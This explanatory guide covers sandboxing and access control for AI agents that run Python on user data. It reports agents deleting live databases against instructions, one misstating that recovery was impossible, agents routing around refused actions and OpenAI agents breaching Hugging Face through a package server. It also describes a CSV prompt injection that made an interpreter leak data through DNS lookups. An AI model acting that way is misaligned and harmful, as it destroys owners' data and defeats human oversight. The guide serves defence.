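A container gives the code its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network. Python runs at almost full speed and can use any library that works on Linux. How much data it can analyse depends on how much memory the developer provides. The main weakness is that the container shares the host machine's kernel. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, kernel restrictions reduce what the code can request, but the same kernel still has to enforce them. A kernel bug can therefore let code escape even from a correctly configured container.

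gVisor, an open-source program from Google, was created to defend against such bugs. gVisor gives each sandbox its own application kernel, an ordinary program that does the work a host's kernel would normally do. It intercepts the code's system calls and handles them itself. It also runs inside restrictions of its own, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains, so code that took control of gVisor would still face another barrier.

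gVisor starts quickly and uses little extra memory, but each system call takes longer. *Sandboxing Untrusted Containers with gVisor* attributes the delay to the extra steps between the code, gVisor and the host's kernel. Adding up a column already in memory needs few system calls, so an owner would hardly notice the difference. Opening 50,000 small files needs many. Most data libraries work normally, but software that uses rare features of Linux may fail. gVisor supports graphics processors by passing requests to the host's own drivers, so a sandbox with one shares more software with the host.

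A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, simulates only a few devices, so its virtual machines start much faster than ordinary ones. Code that exploits a bug in the inner kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs a second flaw, in Firecracker or the hardware, to reach the host. Standard Linux libraries work, and calculations run at close to normal speed, but every sandbox needs memory for its own kernel.

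Isolation is weaker if the virtual machine shares a folder with the host. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in small virtual machines, gives each agent its own kernel and file system. But @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports that the agent by default works directly in a folder on the developer's computer, and that scripts it changes there can run later outside the sandbox. Developers can choose to give the agent a separate copy of the folder instead. A data agent's output needs similar care, because a spreadsheet or web page saved by its code can contain active content that runs when the owner opens the file.

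WebAssembly is a code format that browsers run in a sandbox. Developers have compiled Python, pandas and many other libraries to it, so an analysis can run on the user's computer. The agent provider's servers never run the code, and the user doesn't have to upload the file, but the model still receives whatever the code prints.

Running Python in the browser has greater drawbacks than the other methods. The browser must first download Python and its libraries, calculations usually take longer, and libraries with parts written in other languages need a version compiled for WebAssembly. The common form of WebAssembly can use at most 4 GiB of memory, which rules out many large tables. The code may also be able to make web requests or act through the user's login, so the developer should run it in a separate frame that has no access to the rest of the page.

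WebAssembly comes last because it removes the code from the developer's machines. It isn't necessarily safer for the user than a virtual machine on someone else's server, because a flaw in the browser would expose the user's own computer.

### Limits on time, memory and disk

Code can do damage without leaving its sandbox. An endless loop occupies a processor, and a program that keeps writing files can fill the disk. On a shared machine, either can slow or stop other people's work.

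A simple mistake can have the same effect. If the shop has 40,000 orders and 40,000 customers, and the model joins every order to every customer, the result has 1.6 billion rows. With three columns of eight bytes each, it needs about 38 GB of memory, seven times what Anthropic gives a container.

The sandbox should therefore stop a run that exceeds fixed limits on time, memory or disk space, and limit the number of programs the code can start. But limits that are too low stop legitimate work. Pandas often needs memory several times the size of a file to join or sort it, so 2 GB may not be enough for a 1 GB file. Some services also limit file size. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* gives limits of 100 MB for direct uploads and 5 GB for files that come through S3, the company's storage service.

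*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models themselves would refuse to use excessive resources. The benchmark has 1,260 prompts designed to strain the processor, memory or disk. Sixty ask for this directly. The other 1,200 pair each of 60 more tasks with 20 innocent-sounding explanations, such as a claim that the user is adjusting the capacity of a test system.

In mid-2025, Chua sent the prompts to seven models, each using its vendor's interpreter. GPT-4.1 sorted the outcomes into six categories, three of which appear below. In the other three, the tested model proposed a safer task, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do what the prompt asked.

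| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |

The models rarely refused, so limits on the interpreter had to provide most of the protection. Google's 30-second limit probably explains why the newer Gemini models timed out so often and completed fewer tasks. The paper gives Chua's own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another.

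Completing a task was not necessarily harmful. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory. In one "completed" task, a model had to find the largest array that would fit in about 2 GiB, which is a reasonable request. A model that refused all such tasks would also refuse some legitimate analyses.

The refusal rates don't consistently support Chua's conclusion that innocent-sounding explanations weaken the models' defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 13.3% of direct prompts and 4.3% of disguised ones, but o4-mini refused 7.4% of disguised prompts and almost none of the direct ones. The models are now old, but the case for limits on the interpreter doesn't depend on how often a particular model refuses.

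### How Pigment built its sandbox

Pigment's June 2026 account shows how these measures work together. The company already had an agent called the Analyst, with separate tools for a few standard calculations. It wanted the agent to write Python so that each new type of analysis would not have to wait for engineers to build a tool.

Pigment ran the trial on an internal system that held no customer data, using the open-source library llm-sandbox to run the code in containers. Engineers allowed only pandas and NumPy, and used pattern filters to reject code with forbidden features. Each rejection included a reason, so the model could rewrite the code.

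One filter rejected import statements because the software added the permitted imports itself, but the model kept writing its own whatever the prompt said. Each rejection caused a delay and wasted a container, because the library started one before checking the code. Pigment solved this by checking for imports before starting the container.

Blondel and colleagues considered the filters acceptable for a trial but far too weak for a live product, so for production they moved the main defences into the infrastructure around the code. Each analysis runs in its own pod, a unit of one or more containers that the company's servers start and stop together.

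| Measure | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No internal or external network access | Sending data out or attacking other systems |
| No passwords, keys or permissions | Using Pigment's accounts |
| A new pod for every run | Leaking data from one run into the next |
| Read-only system files, with temporary folders in memory | Lasting changes to the system |
| Limits on processor use and memory | Slowing down other work |
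| Only essential software in the container | Misusing tools that the analysis doesn't need |
| gVisor and dedicated machines | Reaching other workloads through a kernel bug |

Pigment had only a few weeks to build this, so it ranked the measures by how much risk each removed and how much work each took, and put protection against the most complex attacks last.

Starting a new pod for every run was slow at first. Adding a server took over 30 seconds, and copying the container's software to it took another 8 to 12, so starting the sandbox could take longer than the Analyst now takes to answer a question (about 25 seconds). Pigment therefore keeps idle placeholder pods running. When an analysis arrives, it takes a placeholder's space, and the system starts a replacement in the background. This cut the average start time to between one and two seconds, but Pigment pays for the idle pods.

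A single-use pod also starts each run with no variables left over from earlier runs, but the software has to reload the data every time.

The first release could analyse only a few thousand rows, which was enough for most uses, but some customers had hundreds of thousands. The software outside Pigment's sandbox already had the keys to cloud storage, so it now downloads the data and copies it into the sandbox. Letting the sandbox download the data itself would have required giving it network access and storage keys.

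This added about half a second to an analysis. Pigment copied a table of 990,000 rows in less than a second, only 0.02 seconds more than it took to copy a table about half the size. The test table had just two columns, so wider tables will take longer. Still, cutting off the network slowed analyses very little for Pigment's customers. Blondel and colleagues do not report any attacks on the sandbox, so their account shows that strict isolation is practical but not how well it withstands a skilled attacker.

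### No network, an allowlist or open access

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A developer can block all of it, permit it only to destinations on an allowlist, or leave it unrestricted.

Blocking all network access is safest when the files already contain all the data needed. The shop's owner loses nothing, because both tables are in the sandbox. An analyst who needs today's exchange rates would have to upload them or fetch them with a separate tool. The developer also has to install any packages in advance.

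With open network access, the agent can fetch data and packages whenever it needs them, but harmful code can send private data anywhere. Open access is reasonable when the data is public and the sandbox contains no keys and cannot reach the company's internal systems.

How much an allowlist protects depends on what the permitted sites allow. If a site accepts file uploads, the interpreter can send it the shop's customer list as easily as it can download a public dataset from it. According to @IT, Docker warns that blocking traffic by default gives less protection than it seems to if the list of exceptions is long.

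The allowlist must also cover every kind of traffic. Docker Sandboxes uses a program on the host to check web traffic, requires an explicit address and port for most other connections, and blocks the rest. But in June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reported that the allowlist did not apply to name lookups.

### Why name lookups count as network access

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to turn the site's name into a numerical address. It sends the name to a lookup server, which may forward the request to a server run by the name's owner. The request can therefore reach a stranger's computer even if the sandbox blocks the connection to the website. Each name and answer is short, but repeated lookups can carry data into and out of the sandbox.

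This happened in the AgentCore Code Interpreter, which AWS offers to developers of data agents. In September 2025, the security firm BeyondTrust reported to AWS that DNS lookups still worked in its "Sandbox" network mode. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), AWS had advertised this mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

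The researchers started with a CSV file containing instructions. When the agent read the file, the instructions influenced the Python code it wrote, as a customer's comment could in the shop. The code then used lookups to communicate with the researchers' server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the environment still listed network access as disabled.

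The interpreter's permissions made the flaw more serious. A standard role in AWS's starter kit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and had full access to the account's stored passwords and keys. In the demonstration, the researchers extracted test files that imitated customer records, financial data and credentials. An interpreter that could read only one sales file would have exposed only that file. The code did all this from inside its Firecracker virtual machine, using lookups and permissions that AWS and the account's owner had left open.

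AWS reproduced the problem and released a fix in November 2025, but soon withdrew it. In December, it decided to change the documentation instead, saying the interpreter needed lookups to reach S3. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. In mid-April, AWS closed this route for stealing data, so the original attack no longer works.

AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access". AWS also offers a VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's private network. AWS's automatic configuration check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, passes interpreters in VPC mode but fails those in Public or Sandbox mode.

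VPC mode needs careful configuration too. A test run on 26 April 2026 and reported on a personal blog, haitmg.pl, found that DNS lookups could still carry data out unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which filters them. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a firewall that answers lookups only for names on an allowlist. It can block other lookups or only log them, and logging mode would record a theft without preventing it.

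Developers should therefore test the sandbox instead of relying on the name of a setting. They can register a domain, look it up from inside the sandbox and check whether the request reaches their server. In BeyondTrust's first test, the connection appeared to fail inside the sandbox, but the lookup had reached the researchers' server.

### Package servers and credential proxies

A package server supplies Python libraries to an otherwise offline sandbox. The server often has internet access to fetch new packages, which makes it a possible route out of the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a permitted package server to reach the internet during security tests and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

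The safest arrangement for ordinary data analysis is to install a fixed set of packages before the agent starts and provide no package server. If the agent needs more packages, a package server should offer only approved ones, refuse uploads and have no general internet access. An approved package can still be compromised and run harmful code when the agent imports it. AWS's interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages, according to BeyondTrust.

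A credential proxy is a program outside the sandbox that adds a password or key to the agent's requests, so the code can use an external service without reading the key. The proxy must send each key only to the service it belongs to. In Docker Sandboxes, changes to a third-party add-on could expose keys to unapproved destinations until Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026, according to PCQuest.

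Even a proxy that works correctly lets the code use the account. If the shop's key can delete orders, harmful code can delete them through the proxy while the sandbox is running.

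## How much access to give

A sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it from the agent. If the shop's owner uploads a file of customer names and addresses, the agent can read all of it, delete rows and include a customer's details in its answer. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code warns that a sandboxed agent can still modify any project folder it can write to and, if the sandbox has network access, leak anything it can read.

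The owner has to decide separately what the agent may read, what it may change and what it may release to other people. An agent that totals revenue by region has to read every order but doesn't need to change any.

### Reading data

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. To calculate revenue by region, the agent needs the order amounts, the regions and a customer number to match them, but not names, addresses or phone numbers.

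An owner who works with files can save a copy without those columns. In a database, the owner can create a view, which is a saved query that works like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW customer_regions AS
SELECT DISTINCT customer_id, region
FROM customers;
```

The owner then lets the agent's database account read this view but not the customer table behind it. `DISTINCT` also merges the two identical rows for customer 2, so this view would have prevented the error in the shop's total. But the agent can't discover the duplicate in the original table, and it can't compare revenue by postcode until somebody adds postcodes to the view.

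Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. If a hospital table gives age, village and diagnosis, neighbours may recognise the only 97-year-old in a small village.

Unnecessary access can do harm even when nobody attacks the agent. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe a developer who asked a coding agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them in a web request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. An agent without permission to read that file could not have leaked its contents.

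When an agent uses a hosted model, the data it reads goes to the company that runs the model. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic or another chosen provider, whether or not it runs in a sandbox. For a data agent, this includes everything the code prints for the model. Printing the first five rows of a patient table sends those rows to the provider, even if the interpreter has no network access.

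K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, warn that sending medical or financial records to a provider may break data use agreements or privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. An organisation should therefore check how long the provider keeps data and whether its own contracts allow the transfer. One alternative is to have the model write code without seeing the values. Another is to run an open model on the organisation's own computers, which keeps the data in-house but may mean using a weaker model.

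### Changing data

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes software development tools, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems but left the agent able to delete data.

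When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when queries came back empty. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works with a development database while the published app uses another, so changes during development don't directly affect live data. Replit also offers scheduled backups, and a user has to type "restore" before one replaces the current data.

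Keeping test and live databases separate offers little protection if one key gives access to both. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent was trying to fix a credential problem and assumed that the storage it was deleting was used only by the test environment. Its key had broad permissions across environments, and the cloud provider stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one request deleted both in nine seconds.

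Accounts of the recovery differ. Jacobs says the company started from a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

Using a newer model doesn't remove the risk. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

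Such losses are easier to prevent with a data agent than with a coding agent, because most analyses don't need to change the original data. The shop's owner can give the agent a copy of the database, an account that can only read it, and a separate folder for results. If the copy is from last night, the agent can report last month's revenue but not this afternoon's orders. A read-only account on the live database would give the agent current data, but a badly written query could still slow down the shop's website.

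The owner also needs backups that the agent's account cannot delete, and should practise restoring one before an emergency.

### What failure reports show about destructive acts

Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 134 of these (24.5%), the agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. Users reported data loss in 170 cases, and the researchers rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity.

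More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that tasks that change things are much riskier than those that only read or generate text. The counts alone can't establish this, because nobody knows how many tasks of each kind succeeded. The severity ratings are better evidence. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and setup were high or critical, while over half of those in documentation and in optimisation were less serious. People may be more likely to report dramatic failures, and the study covers coding agents. The 24.5% figure is therefore not the chance that a data agent will delete something.

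An owner shouldn't rely on telling the agent to leave the original files alone, because the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint in 221 of the 547 reported cases.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the 207 that involved actual harm or a working attack, 44% concerned unwanted writing, such as replacing real content with generated data, and 39% concerned deletion. Blocking deletion is therefore not enough, because an agent can also destroy order records by saving a summary over the original file. Of the cases where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% involved some permanent loss.

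Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps every change separate from the original files until the user accepts it. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier version.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage would probably be harder to spot in a large folder.

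YoloFS can't undo a leak, such as a stranger learning a password, so it prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

### Releasing results

An answer can reveal private data even if it contains only totals and no names. Suppose ten employees earn a total of 500,000, and nine of them earn a total of 440,000. Subtracting one total from the other, which is called differencing, shows that the tenth earns 500,000 − 440,000 = 60,000.

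Totals can also reveal one person's data by accident. If a company reports a payroll of 440,000 for nine people in June and 500,000 for ten in July, and nobody's pay has changed, any reader can work out that the new employee earns 60,000.

The shop's report has a simpler version of this problem. Customer 2 is the only customer in the South, so the regional total of 200 is what that person spent.

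Small-cell suppression means withholding any figure based on fewer than a set number of people, such as five. The shop would leave South blank. But if the report still gives 400 for North and 600 overall, a reader can recover the 200 by subtraction, so the shop has to withhold a second figure.

Suppression doesn't prevent the salary leak either. Groups of ten and nine people both meet a minimum size of five, even though they differ by only one person. The software could refuse a total if its group is too similar to an earlier one, but a user can still work out the salary by combining several permitted totals. Allowing totals only for fixed groups, such as whole departments, is safer, but it rules out many useful questions. The software must also keep a record of earlier answers across conversations, since a user can ask for one total today and the other tomorrow.

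Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer so that no individual's data can change the likely results much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, M the method that produces the noisy answer, and S any set of possible answers. The method is differentially private if:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the answer. With ε = 1, including that person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

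Suppose no salary can exceed 100,000. One person can then change the total by at most 100,000, and the standard method for ε = 1 adds noise that raises or lowers the total by 100,000 on average. The difference between the two noisy payroll totals would be off by 150,000 on average, enough to hide a salary of 60,000. But the same noise makes the total for ten people almost useless. For 10,000 employees who earn 500 million in total, the noise averages only 0.02% of the payroll.

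Each answer weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. After 20 answers at ε = 1, the guarantee is only that the combined answers are at most e^20, or almost 500 million, times as likely with a person's record in the data as without it, which is no real protection. An organisation therefore has to limit the total ε across all answers, and a data agent that explores a table freely could reach that limit in one session. Noise also makes checking harder, because the regional totals no longer add up exactly to the overall total.

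Whichever method the organisation chooses, ordinary software outside the sandbox should apply it to everything that leaves. If the agent applied the method itself, a mistake in its code could bypass it.

### Free code inside a strict boundary

If the model can run any code inside a sandbox, it can inspect a strange column, try a second method and recover from errors without waiting for anyone. This works best when the sandbox has no network access and holds only copies of data that the user is already allowed to see. The code can still ruin the copies or give a wrong answer, but it can't damage the originals or send the data to outsiders.

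A boundary also saves users many interruptions. By default, Claude Code asks permission before most commands. With its sandbox on, it can work freely in permitted folders and connect to approved sites, and it asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

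The boundary must cover every tool the agent has. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or outside connectors, which run directly on the user's computer. Similarly, a data agent's interpreter could be offline while a separate email tool can still send the customer list to anyone.

Users may turn off restrictions that are too tight. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes sometimes blocked legitimate work, and that repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Limits should therefore allow the work that the job normally requires.

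### Human approval

A person can make decisions that depend on facts outside the data. For example, a shop owner knows whether the shop's accountant should receive the customer list, even though the code can't show it. Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to describe, such as sending a file to another company.

User approval works much less well as a check on every command. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let actions run without review. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so developers shouldn't take it as a sign of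 trust.

Asking a reviewer for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. At 30 seconds each, 500 requests would take more than four hours. Suppose ten of the agent's actions that day are harmful. A reviewer who receives all ten among 500 requests may be tired enough to reject only four. If the software refers 20 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, an attentive reviewer might reject seven.

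Even an attentive reviewer may not have the information needed to judge a request. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant facts may lie outside the action. A request to report the salaries of nine employees looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent has already reported the total for ten, so the tenth salary can be found by subtraction.

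An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. If the owner refuses to let the agent email the customer list, it may upload the list somewhere else unless the software blocks every way of sending it out.

Developers can have software review the requests instead. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who analysed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on automated review they couldn't inspect.

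*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests sorting actions by risk into those that go ahead automatically, those that need approval, and those that are never allowed. It also proposes letting users undo mistakes, so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar way of limiting requests in Codex, which lets operations inside its sandbox proceed and interrupts the user only when one would reach outside it.

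Each request from a data agent should describe the effect in plain words, such as "Send 40,000 customer names and addresses to this email address". The owner can judge that in seconds, but couldn't judge 50 lines of Python as quickly.

### Fixed tools instead of code

An organisation can stop the model from running its own code and give it a set of tested tools instead. K and colleagues built 100 such tools for InData, a benchmark published in November 2025. To find the average order in the North, for example, the model would call one tool that saves the northern rows in a temporary file and returns only the file's name. The model would pass that name to a second tool, which returns the average. The tools can't alter the original data, and the researchers removed any that returned individual rows.

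Limiting the model to prewritten tools works best when many people ask predictable questions about sensitive data. Engineers can test each tool once and build in rules such as a minimum group size, and a planted instruction can't make the model run any other code.

The cost is lower accuracy on long tasks. InData has 2,063 questions about 114 small tables. Easy questions usually take fewer than five tool calls, while hard ones often take more than 15. The best model on the hard questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored as follows:

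| Difficulty | Writing Python | Fixed tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Hard | 94.0% | 69.6% |

With Python, the model can write a filter, a comparison and a ratio in one program, whereas with fixed tools it has to choose each operation in turn and keep track of the temporary files. Small obstacles add more steps. When K and colleagues made small changes to the column names in the questions, such as replacing underscores with spaces, the score on hard questions fell from 69.6% to 61.0%.

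Many of the failures were visible to the user. On hard questions with fixed tools, gpt-oss-120b gave up 9% of the time and ran out of turns another 15% of the time. These runs could account for up to 24 of the 30.4 percentage points it lost. A user who gets no answer can ask an analyst, which is usually better than relying on a wrong answer.

The comparison somewhat favours Python because K and colleagues kept only questions for which programs from at least four of five models ran and all the valid results agreed. Some of those questions may be impossible with the 100 tools, although at least one of two models solved 85.1% of the hard questions with the tools when also given the correct Python code and five sample rows. On the other hand, each question uses a single table with at most ten columns, so the benchmark doesn't test joins like the one that went wrong in the shop.

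K and colleagues tested 15 open models available in 2025. Newer models are generally better at long tasks, so the gap has probably narrowed, but we can't tell from these results by how much. An organisation considering fixed tools should test its chosen model on its own longest questions.

Giving gpt-oss-120b the correct Python code as a guide raised its score on hard questions to 74.9%. K and colleagues therefore suggest having a model write a plan in Python, then carry it out with the tools. A company can also build larger tools for common tasks, such as one that calculates revenue by region. But every new kind of question then has to wait for an engineer, as it did at Pigment.

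Fixed tools don't prevent leaks by themselves. If one tool can select a single employee and another can average salaries, using them together reveals that employee's salary. K and colleagues warn that even totals and averages can reveal sensitive information if somebody asks for enough of them. They recommend running an open model locally for highly confidential data.

### Three deployments

The three approaches work well together. Code can run freely on a disposable copy, while a person approves anything that leaves and fixed tools handle the most sensitive records.

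The right mix of access and safeguards depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whom it would affect. Someone analysing their own spending mostly risks their own time. In a data warehouse, the central database a company uses for analysis, a mistake can expose customers' data or mislead colleagues. A mistake with hospital records can harm patients who never chose to use the agent.

The settings below are starting points. For example, a hospital researcher who needs unusual statistics might reasonably run unrestricted code in an offline sandbox on records without names, as long as a specialist checks every result before release.

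| Deployment | Limit that fits | Cost to the user | Why it is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal spreadsheet | **Data:** free code on a copy of the file | Copying results back into the original | A mistake can't destroy the only copy |
| Personal spreadsheet | **Network:** none | Uploading outside data, such as exchange rates, by hand | The file usually contains everything the task needs |
| Personal spreadsheet | **Approval:** only before replacing the original | One decision at the end | Everything else affects only the copy |
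| Personal spreadsheet | **Fallback:** a script, or a few sums with the working shown | Running the script or checking the sums | An error does little harm |
| Company warehouse | **Data:** free code on read-only views without personal columns | Waiting for somebody to add a missing column | Most business questions need totals, not names |
| Company warehouse | **Network:** a connection to the warehouse only | No new packages or web data without a request | Harmful code has fewer ways to send data out |
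| Company warehouse | **Approval:** before changing shared tables or sending results outside the company | A delay for each of these actions | They are rare, and other people depend on them |
| Company warehouse | **Fallback:** labelled partial results, or a query for an analyst to run | A slower or incomplete answer | Colleagues may mistake an estimate for an official figure |
| Hospital records | **Data:** fixed tools with minimum group sizes | More failures on long questions, and few answers about rare diseases | The model never receives individual records |
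| Hospital records | **Network:** none outside the hospital, with a local model | Possibly a weaker model, and computers to maintain | No outside provider receives patient data |
| Hospital records | **Approval:** a privacy specialist checks each new tool and each release | Waiting, perhaps for days | The hospital can't take back a released record |
| Hospital records | **Fallback:** decline and refer the question to an authorised analyst | No immediate answer | A made-up or estimated figure could affect a patient's care |
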